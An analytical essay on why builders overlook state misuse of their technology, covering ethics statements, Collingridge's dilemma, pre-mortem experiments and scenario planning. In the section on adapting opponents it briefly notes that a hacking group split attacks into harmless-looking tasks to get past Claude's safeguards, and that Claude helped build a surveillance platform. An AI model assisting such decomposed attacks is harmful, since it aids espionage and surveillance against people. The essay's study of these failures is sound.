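The interviewees said that publishing quickly advances a career and stopping to think about misuse doesn't. Some believed their university's ethics board would catch any problem, but those boards protect study participants, and US federal rules bar them from reviewing a study's wider effects on society. Others saw their good intentions as a safeguard. One professor, whose research aims to reduce a social problem, said that "it doesn't make sense for me to worry about the negative consequences". This reasoning resembles Merton's point about basic values,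 and it may be particularly misleading about hostile states, whose plans don't depend on the inventor's intentions.

The interviews are limited evidence about companies. Do and colleagues chose participants to cover many fields and asked about all unintended consequences, not only state misuse. They also suspect that academics have less reason than companies to look for harms, because academics are less likely to face a public backlash.

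A larger test came in 2020, when NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required authors to add a statement on the broader impact of their work, including possible negative consequences. Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. They averaged 169 words. About 10% of authors effectively opted out, for example by writing "not applicable", and the share was 25% in theoretical work but 2% in applied work. Words meaning "positive" appeared 4.6 times per statement and words meaning "negative" 3.6 times, though this is a crude measure of what authors thought.

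The word "surveillance" appeared 79 times in the collection and "malicious" 113 times, compared with 403 for "privacy". Because a statement could use a word more than once, at most about 4% of the statements used "surveillance" and 6% used "malicious". Some authors will have described the same dangers in other words, and some of the surveillance mentioned may have been by companies rather than states.

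*Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) sorted a random sample of 300 of the statements by theme. Privacy, a category that included surveillance, came up in 19.3%, and effects on the media, chiefly misinformation, in 6%. Efficiency was more common than either, at 30%. Some authors warned that a "malicious actor" could misuse their work, but the paper did not count these warnings. The best available evidence suggests that authors seldom mentioned surveillance, but neither study recorded how often they named a government as the likely abuser.

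The statements are thin partly because people spent little time on them. In a small survey by Abuhamad and Rheault, which Ashurst and colleagues cite, the vast majority of authors had spent less than two hours on theirs. The longest statement, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on its GPT-3 language model and discussed misuse in detail. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on this analysis. It's only one paper, but it fits the idea that people examine misuse when it is their job.

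NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist in 2021. The checklist text in *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (2026) gives disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance as examples of harm, but authors can still answer that their work has no societal impact if they explain why. Another conference template, reproduced in *Tool-Genesis* (2026), requires even less. It offers authors a ready-made sentence saying that their work has many potential consequences, "none which we feel must be specifically highlighted here".

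### Warnings do not move the people who decide

A company can also fail to address a hostile use because the people who know about it lack the power to act. If so, we would expect to find specific warnings that arrived in time but went to people who couldn't act on them. A company that simply didn't know would change course soon after someone informed it.

Facebook took three years after David Madden's briefing on Myanmar to remove the army's main accounts. Ressa's case suggests that publicity mattered, because Facebook responded two months after her private warning, when the information was the same but the public had seen it.

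Nadya Bliss, the white paper's lead author, makes the same complaint about the industry in ASU News' *Anticipating how technology can be manipulated to cause harm* (2024). She says that some of the harms of the past decade should have been anticipated and that "some absolutely were. Unfortunately, not enough people listened." She doesn't say who gave those warnings or who ignored them.

Interviews by Do and colleagues show how a concern can get lost even in a small group. Several doctoral students assumed their advisers had already thought about harmful uses, while several professors assumed their students were prepared because most now take ethics courses. Other interviewees described colleagues who left the matter to policymakers. Each person could believe someone else was responsible, so nobody checked.

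A more charitable explanation for Facebook's delay is that employees may have passed the warnings on, but managers judged them less urgent than others. Public accounts of the meetings describe what visitors told Facebook's staff but contain little about what the staff did next, so they don't show whether managers never received the warnings or received them and gave them lower priority.

### Collingridge's dilemma

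The British scholar David Collingridge argued in a 1980 book that society can easily control a technology in its early stages but does not yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, control has become slow and expensive. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes a shorter version of his argument: "When change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen".

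Starlink followed this sequence closely. In the first weeks of Russia's invasion of Ukraine, nobody had a list of who owned which terminal, and making one would have seemed a strange priority. Two years later, Russian use was obvious, but by then Ukraine's army depended on many terminals that were on no official list. AI models that anyone can download are even harder to control, because their developers cannot recall the copies.

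Facebook fits the dilemma less well. The company was already huge when the warnings arrived, as expected under the dilemma, but it could still control the misuse with modest effort, because removing a few hundred false accounts did not require it to rebuild anything.

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, tests the dilemma against several decades of experience and finds it real but far from absolute. The article points out that control requires both knowledge of the risk and the capacity to act on it, and that strength in one can make up for weakness in the other. For example, nobody can calculate every way a nuclear reactor might fail, but the risk can still be controlled because reactors are few, competent organisations run them, and engineers can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have also managed many new sources of pollution because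 the chemicals causing the harm were already familiar.

Hostile state use has both of the features that, according to the article, make risks hardest to manage. The risk depends on how people and governments respond to a general capability, and the technology is too loosely defined for rules to fit it. The article lists artificial intelligence as an example of such a technology. Users are scattered, the same function can help or harm, and a rule aimed at the technology may miss the harmful behaviour.

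To deal with the dilemma, Collingridge advised keeping several technical options open, making systems less sensitive to error, and preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018), complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but neglect most of these remedies. Builders who follow this advice have less to foresee. For example, a satellite company that can disable individual terminals from the start does not need to predict which army will smuggle terminals.

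### Opponents adapt

Unlike a natural hazard, a security service studies a platform's defences and adapts to them. If this adaptation is the main problem, we would expect to find that builders foresaw an abuse and blocked it, and that it then returned in another form.

Some of the recent cases fit this pattern. Russia recruited Kyiv residents because Ukraine's whitelist required in-person registration, and the Chinese group GTG-1002 split its attacks into harmless-looking tasks to get them past Claude's training. In both cases the defence helped determine what the attacker did, so a forecast made before the defence existed could not easily have described the attack.

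Adaptation by attackers cannot explain the earliest failures. Facebook had built hardly any defences designed to stop the Internet Research Agency or Myanmar's army, so neither needed to adapt.

Forecasts are harder to score when people act on them, as Merton's self-defeating predictions suggest. Suppose an analyst puts an 80% probability on Russian agents registering terminals over the internet. The designers believe the analyst and require people to register in person, so no agent registers online. The forecast now gets a Brier score of 0.64, much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%, even though it led the designers to prevent the abuse, as the analyst hoped. Analysts can reduce the problem by writing conditional forecasts, such as "if we allow online registration, there is an 80% chance of abuse". But if the company then decides against online registration, nobody can score the forecast.

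### Builders accept the risk

The remaining explanation is that builders know roughly what may happen and go ahead anyway. If so, greater awareness would probably change little. Builders would be more likely to act when public anger, a new law or pressure from an important customer made allowing the abuse worse for them than remedying it.

Incentives discourage builders from analyzing how their technology could be misused. *Social Control of Technological Risks* observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to identifiable people, while its harms are delayed and spread across society. Bliss and colleagues note that many companies reward staff for writing code and for other local gains, and Bliss told ASU News that the race to reach the market first is one reason developers skip this analysis. A firm that pauses to examine misuse bears the whole cost of the delay and may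 lose customers to a competitor.

One of Do and colleagues' interviewees had worked on a computer vision project that made it "easier for the NSA", America's electronic intelligence agency, to spy on people. He reconciled himself to this because "that is kind of why they were funding us". Surveillance was probably the funder's intention, so this is a doubtful case of repurposing, but he did understand the use and continue.

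Builders can also discount a risk by arguing that their contribution makes no difference. The same interviewee said that anyone who wanted to produce fake news on a large scale probably wouldn't have used his team's model. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote a similar impact statement, in which researchers thought their method was unlikely to aid misuse because the underlying technology was already available to everyone. This is sometimes true. For example, some users frustrated by Anthropic's safeguards moved to other models. But every developer in a crowded market can make the same argument, and if all of them accept it, none will take precautions.

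Starlink is the clearest case of an accepted risk, but it doesn't fit the commercial version of this explanation well. SpaceX tolerated the smuggled terminals while its Ukrainian users feared a cut-off, and the public record does not show that it did so to protect sales. Accepting a risk can also be the right decision. For example, whether Anthropic was wise to keep selling Claude Code after the espionage campaign depends on how much attackers and defenders each gain from it.

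Bliss and colleagues call a harm "willfully unforeseen" when a proper analysis would have revealed the danger but the builder had reasons not to carry one out. This category falls between ignorance of a harm and acceptance of it. Bliss and colleagues hold builders responsible for what they should have foreseen, as well as for what they did foresee. The idea is useful, though it invites hindsight bias.

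### Is it mostly a failure of will?

These incentives support the objection that better foresight methods will not help if builders mostly lack the will to act on what they learn. Facebook heard from people who knew the subject, SpaceX knew about the smuggled terminals for two years, and twenty researchers called unintended consequences important but did nothing about them in advance. A foresight exercise could even do harm, because a company that has held a workshop can present it as proof of diligence. Do and colleagues cite earlier research in which ethics checklists for AI obscured who was responsible, and Genus and Stirling say that writing on responsible innovation tends to neglect power and accountability.

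For Starlink, the objection is largely right. By 2024 the people in charge already knew about Russian use but lacked a remedy they were willing to impose. The same problem probably also explains part of Facebook's delay.

This explanation fits the AI cases less well. Anthropic had already banned surveillance when Claude helped build Mali's platform, but the company lacked a way to tell a spy from a telephone engineer. A more determined company might have vetted its customers more strictly, but it would still have needed to know what to look for.

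The interviews also contain evidence that some researchers will change course when they have concrete information about consequences. Of the 18 who recalled unintended consequences of their own work, 13 said the experience had changed their later decisions, and three of them had ended a project or dropped an idea. One was a doctoral student whose adviser had rejected a proposal because it could have harmful uses. Changing course is much easier for an academic than for a company with millions of customers.

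Willingness to act also depends on how easy a warning is to dismiss, and a written, dated forecast is harder to dismiss than a conversation. Nanayakkara and colleagues quote the philosopher Heather Douglas's distinction between negligence, which is failing to foresee and mitigate an unreasonable risk, and recklessness, which is proceeding despite foreseeing it. A builder that recorded a high probability of hostile use and did nothing cannot claim that nobody saw the danger, as it could with no forecast on file.

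The dispute over what Dmytro Shymkiv told Facebook in Kyiv in June 2015 shows the problem with not keeping a record. Suppose that in July Facebook had recorded a 30% chance that a Russian organisation would run at least 100 accounts posing as Americans before election day, and had named an executive to decide how to respond. Nobody would later have had to rely on memories of the meeting, and the executive would have had to explain any decision not to act. There might have been a good reason, such as fifty more serious risks with the same probability.

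The same property gives companies a reason not to keep such records. Lawyers may advise against writing down a danger because a court could later read the record, and an employee who believes a harm has a 30% chance of happening may write 5%. The Brier score encourages honesty only if forecasters care more about their score than about displeasing their employer. Two of the researchers in Do and colleagues' study discovered harms after publication and wanted to report them, but found no practical way to amend their papers and thought reporting could damage their careers. A forecast is therefore more likely to constrain a company if someone outside the team, such as a board member or a regulator, has a copy and can ask about it.

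How much difference this would make is uncertain. The NeurIPS statements are a partial precedent, since authors published them under their own names. But the authors did not have to give probabilities. Nanayakkara and colleagues found that only 24% of the statements they read indicated who should deal with the problems, and wrote that it was too early to know whether the exercise had changed anyone's research.

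## Does imagining failure in advance reveal threats?

A company can estimate the probability of a danger only after someone has thought of it. The American psychologist Gary Klein devised the pre-mortem, a way to look for dangers that takes about an hour and needs only paper and the people already working on the project. Clinics, investment firms and nuclear sites have since adopted it.

### The procedure

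A staff handout, the US National Weather Service's *The Pre-Mortem*, gives the steps from a 2003 book by Klein:

1. The team makes sure that everyone knows the plan.
2. The leader pretends to look into a crystal ball and announces that the plan has failed, completely and embarrassingly. The crystal ball does not show why.
3. Each person spends three minutes writing down every reason they can think of for the failure.
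4. People read out one reason each, in turn, while a facilitator records them on a whiteboard. They keep going round until they have read out everything.
5. The team deals with the two or three most worrying reasons and arranges another meeting about the rest.
6. Every three or four months the team takes the list out again and looks for early signs of trouble.

Klein published a similar version in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007. In it, people write down reasons for the imagined failure, especially problems they would normally keep to themselves out of politeness or for political reasons. The project manager then reads out the first reason.

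The usual announcement, that the project has failed, does not suit hostile state use very well. People asked why a project failed tend to think of late deliveries and overspent budgets, but Facebook was thriving when the Internet Research Agency used it. To hear about governments, a leader would have to announce that the product succeeded and that a security service then used it to hunt down critics.

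### Why it might work

Treating failure as certain may help people think of more threats. According to the Weather Service's handout, people who worry about a plan still assume that it will work, which limits the problems they think of. If they assume instead that it has already failed, they only have to explain why.

The other is permission to dissent. McKinsey Quarterly describes the start of a project as the time when a team is most harmonious and raising a problem can seem obstructive or disloyal. In a pre-mortem, raising problems is the task. Patty McDermott (2023), writing for the American research organisation MITRE, describes a class that Klein taught in 2022. He gave participants time to study the agenda and asked for comments, but nobody spoke. McDermott had noticed oddities in the order of events but explained them away. Klein had set this up as part of the lesson.

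One of Klein's own examples, retold by the economist Jason Collins in *The premortem*, also depends on dissent. A military team was developing software for planning air campaigns. A member who had been silent until the pre-mortem said that the algorithms would not run efficiently on laptops in the field. The developers already had a shortcut that solved the problem but had been reluctant to mention it.

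If a pre-mortem works mainly by making people treat failure as certain, it might help a team think of abuses that are new to everyone present. Permission to dissent can only bring out what somebody in the room already knows. It might have helped a Facebook employee who had heard David Madden's briefing on Myanmar to repeat it in front of managers, but it would not have taught a room of engineers what a security service wants.

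### The 30% claim

In an experiment that Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington published in 1989, participants who imagined that an event had definitely happened gave about 30% more reasons for it than those who considered that it might happen. As Collins points out, the researchers did not assess whether the reasons were any good. Yet advocates often use the figure to claim that imagining failure makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for an outcome.

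The claim became stronger as people repeated it. In a 2007 article, Klein wrote that the technique "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", adding the word "correctly". A health study, *Multi-method approaches to develop and refine a tobacco cessation workflow*, says the technique "enhanced the accuracy of identifying future outcomes by 30%". This describes an improvement in forecasting, which the 1989 experiment did not test.

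Suppose a team lists ten reasons why its project might fail, and four of them are real dangers. If the technique produces 30% more reasons, the team lists thirteen. If the three extra reasons are as good as the others, the team has found about five real dangers. If all three are fanciful, it has still found only four, and the share of real dangers on its list has fallen from 40% to 31%. The 1989 result is compatible with both cases, so it is evidence that the technique yields more ideas, but not that it predicts correctly.

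### Effects on confidence

*Evaluating the effectiveness of the PreMortem technique on plan confidence* (Veinott, Klein and Wiggins, 2010) compared five conditions in which 178 university students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. Collins reports that imagining the plan had already failed (a pre-mortem) lowered students' confidence in it by about twice as much as listing pros and cons, or cons alone. The students then thought of solutions, and confidence rose most in the pre-mortem group.

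But the students judged a plan on paper, with no outcome to compare with their ratings, so the experiment cannot show whether either change was justified.

*Premortem*, by Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott, describes a smaller test from 2020. The researchers gave 53 students an email in which their university's IT department reported a possible security breach and told everyone to change their password within five days. One group did a pre-mortem by imagining that this plan had failed, another imagined that it had succeeded, and a third did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the pre-mortem group than in the other two, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.024). The study did not compare the pre-mortem with ordinary brainstorming.

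In a second experiment, with 43 students, pre-mortems done alone and in groups had similar effects on confidence. The printed statistics are inconsistent, probably because a zero is missing after a decimal point, but the difference is far from significant either way. With so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Keysor and colleagues also conclude that the technique improved idea generation, but they report only ratings of confidence and understanding, and leave the analysis of reasons and solutions to future studies.

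The largest experiments are less favourable. *Problems with Premortems*, by Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, reports three preregistered studies (with plans recorded in advance) of people recruited online. They covered predictions about the NBA basketball playoffs (937 people), fantasy football (708) and personal health goals (615). A pilot with 85 people used word puzzles. Participants made a prediction or set a goal, and the pre-mortem group then imagined a bad result and gave at least two reasons for it. Others imagined a good result, imagined a result without being told whether it was good or bad, or imagined nothing.

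The pre-mortem lowered confidence, especially compared with imagining success. It also made people more likely to blame their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck or the weather, instead of their own skill or effort. It didn't affect whether they acted to improve their results, for example by doing research or updating a prediction. Gandhi and colleagues say that the method reduces overconfidence, but the results they present don't compare people's confidence ratings with how well they did.

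When searching for hostile uses, a team that tends to blame outside causes might think of a foreign intelligence service sooner, since it is outside the company's control. But the team might also write down "Russia" without asking which of the company's own registration rules would let Russian agents sign up.

### Effects on ideas and plans

Gallop, Willy and Bischoff made the actual comparison with brainstorming in 2016. As Collins describes it, they randomly assigned 101 experienced programme managers and engineers to teams of four to six and trained each team in one of the two techniques. The teams then had 45 minutes to find risks in a plan to add a fuse to a torpedo so that it would explode near its target rather than on contact. A panel of senior academics, who did not know which technique each team had used, scored each risk for creativity and plausibility. Risks that scored above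 70 on both counted as high-quality.

The pre-mortem teams found significantly more high-quality risks and proposed more effective changes to the plan. Gallop's dissertation, *How to Catch a Black Swan*, reports that the pre-mortem beat brainstorming in three of the hypothesis tests. This is the best evidence that the technique produces good ideas as well as more of them, though the 101 participants formed only about 17 to 25 teams.

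It is less clear that the pre-mortem works better than other exercises about failure. In one experiment at Michigan Technological University, 72 people evaluated a plan for an engineering task, either by pre-mortem or by imagining the worst case. The two groups did not differ significantly in how many reasons for failure and solutions they gave. In another experiment, with 82 people and a more complex and unfamiliar plan, the pre-mortem produced more reasons. In both experiments, the two methods produced different kinds of reasons, so a team might benefit from using both.

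A field experiment at the same university tested whether the method improves what people do. *Premortem light* (2016) reports that 48 officer cadets (52 in a later account) completed six unfamiliar challenges in small teams. Each team used a short pre-mortem for half of the challenges and its usual way of checking a plan for the other half. With the pre-mortem, teams made better plans, got stuck on one approach less often and committed fewer errors, without taking longer overall.

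Here the foresight method changed the cadets' decisions, and the changed decisions led to better performance. But the cadets found out within minutes whether their plan worked, while a company may learn only years later, if at all, that a government has misused its product.

The Energy Facility Contractors Group (EFCOG), whose members run sites for the US Department of Energy, has published a much larger set of real cases. Its *Use of Premortem Technique in Risk Identification* covers 39 pre-mortems at the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina. The sessions took about three hours each and identified 1,232 risks in total, with an average of 32 per session and a maximum of 60. EFCOG concludes that the method finds risks "far more efficiently than other techniques", but gives no comparable figures for them.

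### Did the listed reasons come true?

EFCOG's report says that the site's project teams eventually had 425 risks on their official registers, and that 313 of them (74%) came from the pre-mortems. Later reviews of each part of the projects added the other 112. The 74% is a share of the risks that people thought worth writing down, which need not be real threats, so it does not measure recall. The report does not record how many of the listed risks happened, or what went wrong that nobody had listed. The pre-mortems also came first, so they had the first chance to find the obvious risks.

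The torpedo experiment came closer to testing recall, meaning whether teams name the problems that really occurred. Its scenario was based on a real project, and the panel checked which teams had named the rare, serious problems that the people on that project had missed. The pre-mortem teams named them more often.

It is still only one case, and the researchers already knew that the project had gone badly. A technique that requires people to assume failure has an advantage when the project did fail. A fairer test would mix failed projects with successful ones and count false alarms as well as hits.

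None of these experiments had people list reasons before an event and then checked each reason against what happened. The nearest equivalent used language models instead of people. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 instructions, one of which asked for a pre-mortem, on four models from 2024. The models answered 100 yes-or-no questions about events later that year. The pre-mortem instruction improved the Brier score by 0.008 compared with simply asking for a probability, and the models' average scores were between 0.208 and 0.227. A difference that small could easily be due to chance, and asking for pros and cons worked just as well.

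The pre-mortem instruction did not make the models more cautious, either. Their forecasts averaged 15.4 percentage points from 50% with the instruction, compared with 13.4 without it. The experiment is weak evidence about what a pre-mortem does for a team of engineers, because it used models that are now far behind the best ones and scored only their probabilities, not their reasons.

Newer models have trouble with a related task. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) asked models to name in advance the factual questions their forecasts would depend on. The researchers then generated many forecasts of the same event and extracted the questions on which those forecasts disagreed. The events were 59 college basketball games and 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The two sets of questions overlapped less than they would have if shuffled at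 random. This shows that models are bad at anticipating their own disagreements, not that they are bad at predicting events, but it is a reason to be wary of asking a model once for the main ways a product could go wrong and treating the answer as complete.

Listing possible harms before answering can make an AI model's answers less harmful. In *InvThink*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) told models to list possible harms, analyse their consequences and set limits before answering a request. They used 2,652 harmful requests about finance, law and medicine, and had other AI models rate the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. One small model, Qwen-3-8B, averaged 3.12 with no special instruction, 2.39 with an ordinary safety instruction and 2.02 when told to consider harms first. The researchers did not test whether the harms the models listed were the ones that would have occurred.

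### Plans with an opponent

Nobody in these experiments was trying to defeat the plan. Neither the virus in the lockdown case nor the torpedo fuse could deliberately look for ways around it. The password exercise mentioned a security breach, but no attacker took part.

Two former Pentagon officials, Miller and Rosenblum, have used the method on plans that do have opponents. Their *Conducting a pre-mortem* (2017) describes how Miller led an outside team that reviewed American military concepts and strategies from 2002 to 2007. It reports that in a couple of dozen reviews, the team and the officials who had commissioned it always learned something new from the pre-mortem. Miller and Rosenblum favour the technique, and learning something new does not show that any adversary later did what the team had described.

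Nobody can check whether Miller and Rosenblum's pre-mortems revealed threats, because they ran them in trusted groups and kept no written record. They feared that rivals inside government would use a list of flaws to attack a strategy, or that the list would leak to Congress or the press. Companies have similar reasons not to write down the dangers of their products. Secrecy may well make people more candid, but it also keeps the organisation from finding out how good its pre-mortems are.

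The list also goes out of date once the team acts on it, because opponents adapt. Klein's advice to reread the list every few months would help a team notice this, but an old list is unlikely to reveal a route of attack that opened only because of the new defence. To find such a route, the team would need to run a second pre-mortem that assumes the defence has failed.

### Klein's reply

Klein says that people often misapply the method. He wrote the paper *Rendering a Powerful Tool Flaccid: The Misuse of Premortems on Wall Street* with Paul Sonkin and Paul Johnson, both former investors. The three discuss it in the Capital Allocators podcast *Conducting Pre-Mortem Analysis*, which covers the method's shortcomings and its benefits, including greater candour and less overconfidence. A course from Klein's company, described in ShadowBox's *The Power of Pre-mortem*, includes a discussion of what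 often goes wrong when teams apply the method.

He has a point about some of the evidence. Gandhi's participants worked alone online, on their own predictions and goals. They had no colleagues or manager to disagree with, so permission to dissent could not have helped them. They also didn't work through a shared list or meet later to discuss it. Their failure to act may therefore be weak evidence about a product team that follows all of Klein's steps.

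But the steps that make the difference are still unknown. The cadets used a shortened version and did better with it, while Keysor and colleagues found no sign that working in a group affected confidence. Unless advocates specify in advance which changes to the procedure will make it fail, they can blame any bad result on misuse. A direct test would give some teams the full procedure and others a version without the silent writing or the follow-up meeting, then compare their lists with what happened.

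## Does scenario planning improve judgement about the future?

In scenario planning, a team tests its plan against several different futures, sometimes thirty years ahead, whereas in a pre-mortem it usually keeps most of its existing assumptions about the world around the plan.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American institute, developed scenario planning in the 1950s to compare weapons and military strategies. It became famous through the oil company Shell, which began using scenarios in the late 1960s and responded well when oil prices jumped in 1973. By 1981, 38% of America's thousand largest companies reported using it (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014, *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*).

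### From driving forces to four stories

Most practitioners use two axes to build their stories. Chermack, Lindsey and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Perceptions of Organizational Agility*, describe how they did this in four organisations:

1. The researchers interviewed about six people in each organisation about the problems it faced.
2. In workshops, participants listed the forces that might affect one strategic question and ranked them by impact and by uncertainty.
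3. They chose two critical uncertainties as the axes of a grid with four boxes.
4. The researchers wrote a story for each box, using news articles and academic research, and revised it after participants had commented on whether it was plausible, challenging and relevant.
5. Participants scored the organisation's existing strategies from 1 to 10 for risk and benefit in each story.

Suppose a messaging company is deciding whether to let anyone find a user by typing in a phone number. Its staff list driving forces such as advertising prices, cheap smartphones, encryption law and automatic translation. They settle on two important uncertainties: whether governments will be able to force the company to hand over data, and whether people will use the app mainly for private chats or public channels.

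| | Mostly private chats | Mostly public channels |
|---|---|---|
| **Governments can force disclosure** | Police demand the membership lists of private groups | Ministries order channels closed and ask who ran them |
| **Governments cannot force disclosure** | Security services type in lists of numbers to see which dissidents use the app | Security services run channels under false names and look up their critics |

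The phone-number search would help the app grow in all four stories. But in the bottom row, where governments have no legal route to the data, they could use the search to get around the law. If the search were off until a user switched it on, the app would grow more slowly but do less harm in the two worst stories. Planners call a strategy robust if it does reasonably well in every story.

The choice of axes largely determines which possibilities a team considers. If the staff had chosen advertising prices and competition from other apps, all four stories might have left out governments. The axes can also make real possibilities look illogical. A government with full power to demand data might still pose as an ordinary user to keep its interest secret, but a team could easily dismiss that as inconsistent with the top row. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward*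 (2009) cites Postma and Liebl's argument that the two-axis method systematically excludes surprising or paradoxical developments in this way.

### Threatcasting

In threatcasting, a team imagines an attack about ten years ahead and works back from it to the present. The American futurist Brian David Johnson developed the method. In August 2016, 25 people met for two days at the US military academy at West Point to imagine the cyber threats of 2026. They came from the army, government, universities and industry, and included an author of the X-Men comics.

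*A Widening Attack Plain* (Johnson, 2019) describes the procedure. Participants studied seven expert contributions on subjects such as supply chains, artificial intelligence and terrorists' use of technology. They split into seven teams, and each team rolled dice to pick one idea from each contribution, then combined the seven ideas into a story about "a person in a place doing a thing". Finally, the teams listed "gates" (actions the Army could take against the threat) and "flags" (events outside the Army's control that would show that the imagined future was getting closer).

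The workshop produced fourteen futures. In one, terrorists take over internet-connected refrigerators and make them order huge quantities of dairy. The rush of orders delays a shipment of spare radiation detectors, which helps the terrorists get a dirty bomb through a port in New York. In another, a nurse's company makes robots that relieve pain. Foreign actors want to use the technology to enslave dissidents, and somebody makes the robots cause pain instead.

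Rolling dice produces combinations that a team ranking forces by importance would probably never consider. A story about one person may help engineers imagine the aims of a user very different from themselves. However, the attacks imagined with these methods are not necessarily likely.

In *What Is Threatcasting?*, Hyzy (2025) recommends a shorter version for product teams, a two-hour workshop on a single feature that includes marketing and customer support staff. He writes that the evidence supports the method and that companies which had threatcast their supply chains before Covid-19 adapted months faster than unprepared competitors, but he names none of these companies and cites no study.

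### Do scenarios reduce overconfidence?

Researchers often measure forecasters' confidence about a quantity by asking them for a range. A forecaster might be 90% sure that next year's profit margin will be between 4% and 9%. People tend to make these ranges too narrow, so the true figure falls outside their 90% ranges more than 10% of the time.

In 1993 the management scholar Paul Schoemaker published experiments in which MBA students gave ranges for quantities such as profit margins, market shares and Olympic medals. Their ranges widened after they used scenarios. He also tested whether their beliefs were coherent. He explained the benefit of scenarios partly by the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a detailed combination of events more likely than one of the events alone. In his account, a vivid story makes an unusual outcome seem more likely than it is, so people widen their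 ranges to include it, which partly offsets their tendency to set ranges too narrow.

But widening a range improves it only if it was too narrow to begin with, and only if it is widened by roughly the right amount. Scenarios also don't always widen ranges. A note in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Scenario Planning* says that Schoemaker's subjects sometimes narrowed their ranges when he asked them for reasons extreme outcomes might happen, because they did not believe the reasons they gave. This could be a problem when looking for hostile state uses, which often sound far-fetched. An engineer who can think only of ridiculous ways for a product to cause a disaster may become more confident that it is safe.

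Derbyshire and colleagues point out that Schoemaker did not assign students to groups at random and that the questions had little to do with decisions the students might face as managers. They ran a similar experiment and failed to reproduce his result.

Kuhn and Sniezek found the opposite effect in *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996). They gave 186 students one scenario, two scenarios or none, and asked them to forecast quantities such as the murder rate in Chicago over the next fifty years. Reading any scenario made the students more confident, and reading two did not reduce the effect. But the students only read the scenarios, and did not build them or test a plan.

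Phadnis and colleagues studied people more like those who use scenarios at work. They ran three workshops for American transport agencies that were choosing investments in roads, railways and ports for the next 30 years. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. Before the workshop, they each said whether the agency should make each investment and how sure they were. In the workshop, they discussed the investments in one scenario, then saw how other groups had judged the same investments in other scenarios. They then answered the original questions again.

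At an ocean port, experts changed 69.5% of 285 judgements, but their average confidence rose only from 81.1% to 81.4%. At a state transport department, experts changed 55.1% of 343 judgements, again with no significant overall change in confidence. The experts who began most certain were the least likely to change their judgements. At the port, they changed 36.5% of them after a single scenario, compared with 71.3% for all experts.

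After studying a single scenario, experts at the port tended to shift towards the investments their group had found useful in it. When they changed their minds about such an investment, they became more favourable 62.9% of the time, compared with 47.2% for all changed judgements. This comparison is partly circular, because the experts' own votes in the workshop decided which investments counted as useful. But it suggests that teams studying only one scenario may adopt the conclusions they reach within it.

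The agencies needed everyone's advice, so Phadnis and colleagues had no control group of experts who discussed the investments without scenarios. Some of the changes might have happened after any day of discussion.

### When the probabilities add up to more than one

The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that imagining more futures can make probability estimates worse. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he describes asking experts to judge how likely different futures were for countries such as Canada and Japan, before and after they worked through scenarios. Once they had broken the futures down into more detailed stories, their probabilities added up to more than 1. The experts he called foxes, who draw on many ideas, were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, who rely on one big idea.

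If exactly one item on a list must happen, the probabilities of the items must add up to one. Suppose an analyst, Clara, estimates a 40% chance that a state will seriously misuse her company's app in the next two years. Later she reads three scenarios for the first such misuse, which in this example cover every possible kind, and judges the probability of each separately.

| What happens first | One broad question | Separate stories |
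|---|---|---|
| Propaganda | | 25% |
| Tracing dissidents | | 20% |
| Sabotage | | 15% |
| **Any misuse** | **40%** | **60%** |
| **No misuse** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **Total** | **100%** | **120%** |

Each story has reminded Clara of reasons why it might come true, though she has learned nothing new about any government. None of the stories describes "no misuse", so she has left its probability at 60%.

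Clara could divide every figure by 1.2 so that they add up to 100%, but misuse would then have a probability of 50% instead of the original 40%. The higher figure might be more accurate if the stories reminded her of real dangers she had overlooked, or less accurate if they were merely vivid. The only way to find out would be to compare many such forecasts with what actually happened.

The excess is certain to make Clara's Brier score slightly worse. If she takes five percentage points off each of her four final estimates (the three stories and "no misuse"), they add up to 100%, and her mean squared gap falls by 0.0025 whichever of the four happens, even though she knows nothing more about the future.

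A single detailed story can also mislead, because each added detail makes it easier to picture but cannot make it more likely. If a plot requires five events, each with an 80% chance given the earlier ones, its probability is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The refrigerator attack needs at least five steps, and few of them look as likely as 80%.

Schoemaker's explanation and Tetlock's finding therefore reflect the same effect. If stories make unlikely events seem more likely, they may help someone who had ignored those events, but they will mislead someone who needs to compare risks. A product team might use scenarios to find possible misuses, but it should not judge how likely those misuses are by how convincing the stories feel.

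### Effects on decisions and performance

Scenarios may affect people's choices more than their confidence. Phadnis and colleagues held their third workshop at a federal agency, where 27 experts chose how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure. The least flexible option was to commit to specific projects, and the most flexible was to set aside money for a type of infrastructure and decide on projects later. After the experts saw several scenarios, the share of choices for the least flexible option fell from 65.2% to 50.1%, and the share for one of the more flexible options rose from 12.3% to 23.1%.

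This is useful evidence for builders, because Collingridge also advised keeping options open. But the researchers' significance test treated 351 pairs of answers from the same 27 people as independent, so the result is less certain than it looks. Flexibility also has drawbacks, and nobody knows whether the flexible choices will turn out better over 30 years.

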